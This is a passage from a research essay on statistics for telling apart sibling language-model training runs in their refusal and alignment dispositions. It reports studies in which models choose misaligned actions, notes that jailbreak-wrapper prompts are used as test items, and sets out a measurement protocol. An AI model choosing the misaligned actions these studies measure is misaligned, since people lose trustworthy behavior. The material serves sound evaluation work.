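In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with four 6.9B models whose pretraining data contained different material about AI. They asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, both before and after the same post-training. Before post-training, a model trained on many stories of well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on ordinary data. After post-training, with a system prompt asking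 for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the rates were 9% and 34%, so that difference lasted. But a model trained on extra stories of misbehaving AI chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model before post-training, at 51%, and less often afterward.

A questionnaire given to the base models would thus have predicted one difference correctly and gotten the direction of another wrong. It is hard to say how much of either result was due to chance, since each kind of data had only one training run, which took about 20,000 H100 GPU hours. The error bars show variation across eight ways of presenting the questions, not across repeated training runs.

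Zhang and colleagues used models' activations before narrow fine-tuning to explain 20% to 50% of the variance across questions in their alignment scores afterward. This helps predict which questions a given model will answer badly, but siblings may do badly on mostly the same questions. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts, well above chance and without running the model, whether fine-tuning a particular model on a dataset will increase a particular failure. It presumably could not distinguish siblings, since the same description would fit both.

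No published study appears to have made such a prediction for repeated runs of one recipe, but the DataDecide base models and their released refusal labels would allow it. Each of the 25 recipes has three runs, which form three pairs. A researcher could check how often the pair that is most similar by a given metric also has the most similar refusal profiles. Guessing would be right for about 8 of the 25 recipes on average, and for 13 or more only about 4% of the time.

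### How many samples does a disposition take?

With 20 samples per prompt, a refusal rate near one half has a standard error of about 11 points. The difference between two models' rates has a standard error of about 16 points, so they would have to differ by about 31 points on a single prompt to be distinguishable from sampling noise. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, so 20 samples per prompt can be enough to compare whole profiles.

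Rare behavior takes many more samples. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 replies, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* replies is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000. Telling two rates apart is harder still. For 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference) at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

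Detecting the difference between rates of 1 in 1,000 and 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 samples per model. If both rates are ten times lower, it takes about 235,000.

These figures assume independent samples, but prompts on the same subject tend to succeed or fail together. If prompts come in groups of *k*, and results within a group correlate at *r*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and found that this correlation raised the variance of comparisons up to threefold, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.4. With the same group size and correlation, 23,500 samples would become about 70,000. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing models, similarly points out that treating repeated samples of one prompt as independent understates the standard error.

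Jailbreak prompts overlap in this way too. The 1,212 prompts that combine wrappers with requests use only 91 different wrappers, each appearing in 5 to 24 prompts. A sibling that is unusually weak against one wrapper may fail on every prompt that uses it, so conclusions about wrappers in general depend on 91 examples rather than 1,212.

### Why prompts cannot replace runs

A larger prompt set gives a more precise measurement of how two particular models differ, but it doesn't show whether another pair from the same recipe would differ as much. In the model of Knopov and Shvai, the variance of an average over *n* training runs is (*s*² + *v*)/*n*, where *s*² is the variance between runs and *v* is the noise from having a limited number of test items. Adding items reduces only *v*. In one of their cases, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence even if the methods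 were identical, and raising that chance to 80% would have taken twelve runs.

Error bars over prompts can be misleading because they leave out variation between fine-tuning seeds. In Kaplan's internal measurements, using different prompts changed the results by 1% to 3%, while changing the seed changed some of them by about 20% of the full effect of the harmful training.

Studies commonly use three runs per recipe, which is a very small sample. Suppose a metric perfectly separates three runs of one recipe from three runs of another. There are 20 ways to assign six runs to two recipes, three to each, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.10, however many prompts are used. With four runs of each, the minimum is 0.029.

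Counting pairs of models can hide how few pretraining runs a study has. Chang and colleagues compared 48 pairs of models trained with their main recipe, but all 48 came from three pretraining runs, and each run appears in two thirds of the pairs. Sellam and colleagues proposed the Multi-Bootstrap for such data. It accounts for uncertainty from both the pretraining seeds and the test examples by repeatedly resampling them, and it averages over any fine-tuning seeds within each run. But three pretraining seeds allow only ten distinct draws, so the method can't make up for having so few runs.

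Using more runs makes estimates of a recipe's average behavior more precise. In Chang and colleagues' models, the standard error of the estimated average non-refusal rate was 3.44 points with one model and 1.99 points with three base models.

Researchers also need to choose the metric and threshold before seeing the results. Testing four metrics at 16 layers and three token positions gives 192 comparisons, and about ten would pass a 5% test by chance. Researchers can correct for this if they count every comparison they made, as *evalci* does, and not just those they report. They can also search on one set of runs and test the best combination on another, as Chang and colleagues did when they chose a layer for measuring refusal.

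### The metrics side by side

The costs below are rough and assume that both siblings already exist.

| Metric | Access needed | What it ignores by construction | Cost | Tested against a disposition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in average loss | Token probabilities | Which predictions differ | Very low | Yes, and it missed differences in refusal |
| Loss barrier | Weights | Differences that change smoothly between the models | Low, or high with alignment | No, only against shortcuts in text classifiers |
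| KL divergence on ordinary text | Token probabilities | Behavior that the text never calls for | Low | Not between sibling pretraining runs |
| Disagreement rate | Outputs | How confident each model is | Low | Mostly on test questions |
| Refusal profile | Replies | Prompts outside the set | Medium | It measures the disposition directly |
| Sequential test for behavioral shift | Replies | Which prompts produced which scores | Medium | Yes, on models stripped of safety training |
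| Differences described by a language model | Replies | Anything the replies don't show | Medium | Not between sibling pretraining runs |
| CKA and Procrustes distance | Activations | Rotations, and nearly everything in low-variance directions | Low | No, mostly against accuracy |
| Projections on the refusal direction | Activations | Everything outside that direction | Low | Yes, for refusal between runs |
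| Transfer of a steering vector | Activations, with the ability to change them | Whether both models use the direction on the same prompts | Medium | Yes, but it succeeds between runs that refuse differently |
| Crosscoder | Activations | How strongly each model activates a shared feature | High | Yes, on planted quirks, but not between pretraining runs |
| Response to further training | Ability to train | Changes that other kinds of training would cause | High | Yes, for refusal between branches |

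Greater access to the models doesn't always help. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that a language model asked to describe how two models' outputs differ did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described the differences more abstractly.

### A protocol for two siblings of equal loss

Suppose a developer has two base models from the same recipe with the same loss and wants to know whether they will make different assistants.

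1. Write down the dispositions, prompts, layers and thresholds. Then post-train each base model twice, changing only the seed. The four assistants form two pairs of same-run copies, which give the noise floor, and four pairs from separate runs.

2. Run all four assistants on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and compare their probabilities for the first few tokens of a reply. This needs no sampling. Read the prompts with the largest KL divergence, keeping in mind that two refusals can begin with different words.

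3. Draw 20 replies per prompt, or 48,000 in all, and compare the corrected correlations between copies with those between runs. If the models can reason before answering, test them with reasoning both on and off. If the result is unclear, add prompts on new subjects, not paraphrases.

4. Take the 50 prompts with the largest gaps between the runs and draw 100 new replies from each assistant. Gaps that were due to luck will shrink. Have a person read some of the rest, since a classifier may be mislabeling one model's style of refusal.

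5. For any behavior that would be serious even if rare, collect one reply to each of 3,000 varied prompts. Seeing none rules out rates above about 1 in 1,000 for prompts of that kind, at 95% confidence. If both runs show the behavior at about that rate, finding out whether one does it twice as often will take tens of thousands of replies.

6. Measure each prompt's projection on each assistant's own refusal direction. This may reveal requests that both runs always refuse but that one is closer to answering.

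7. Give all four assistants the same further training, with at least two seeds each, and repeat the third step. This is the most expensive measurement, but it is worth doing even if the earlier ones found nothing, because branches with similar refusal rates have gone on to lose different amounts of refusal.

8. Report every comparison. Where the runs differ by no more than the copies do, state the smallest difference that the test would have detected 80% of the time, which is about 2.8 standard errors. With only two pretraining runs, the answer applies to these two models and says little about how much a third run would differ.
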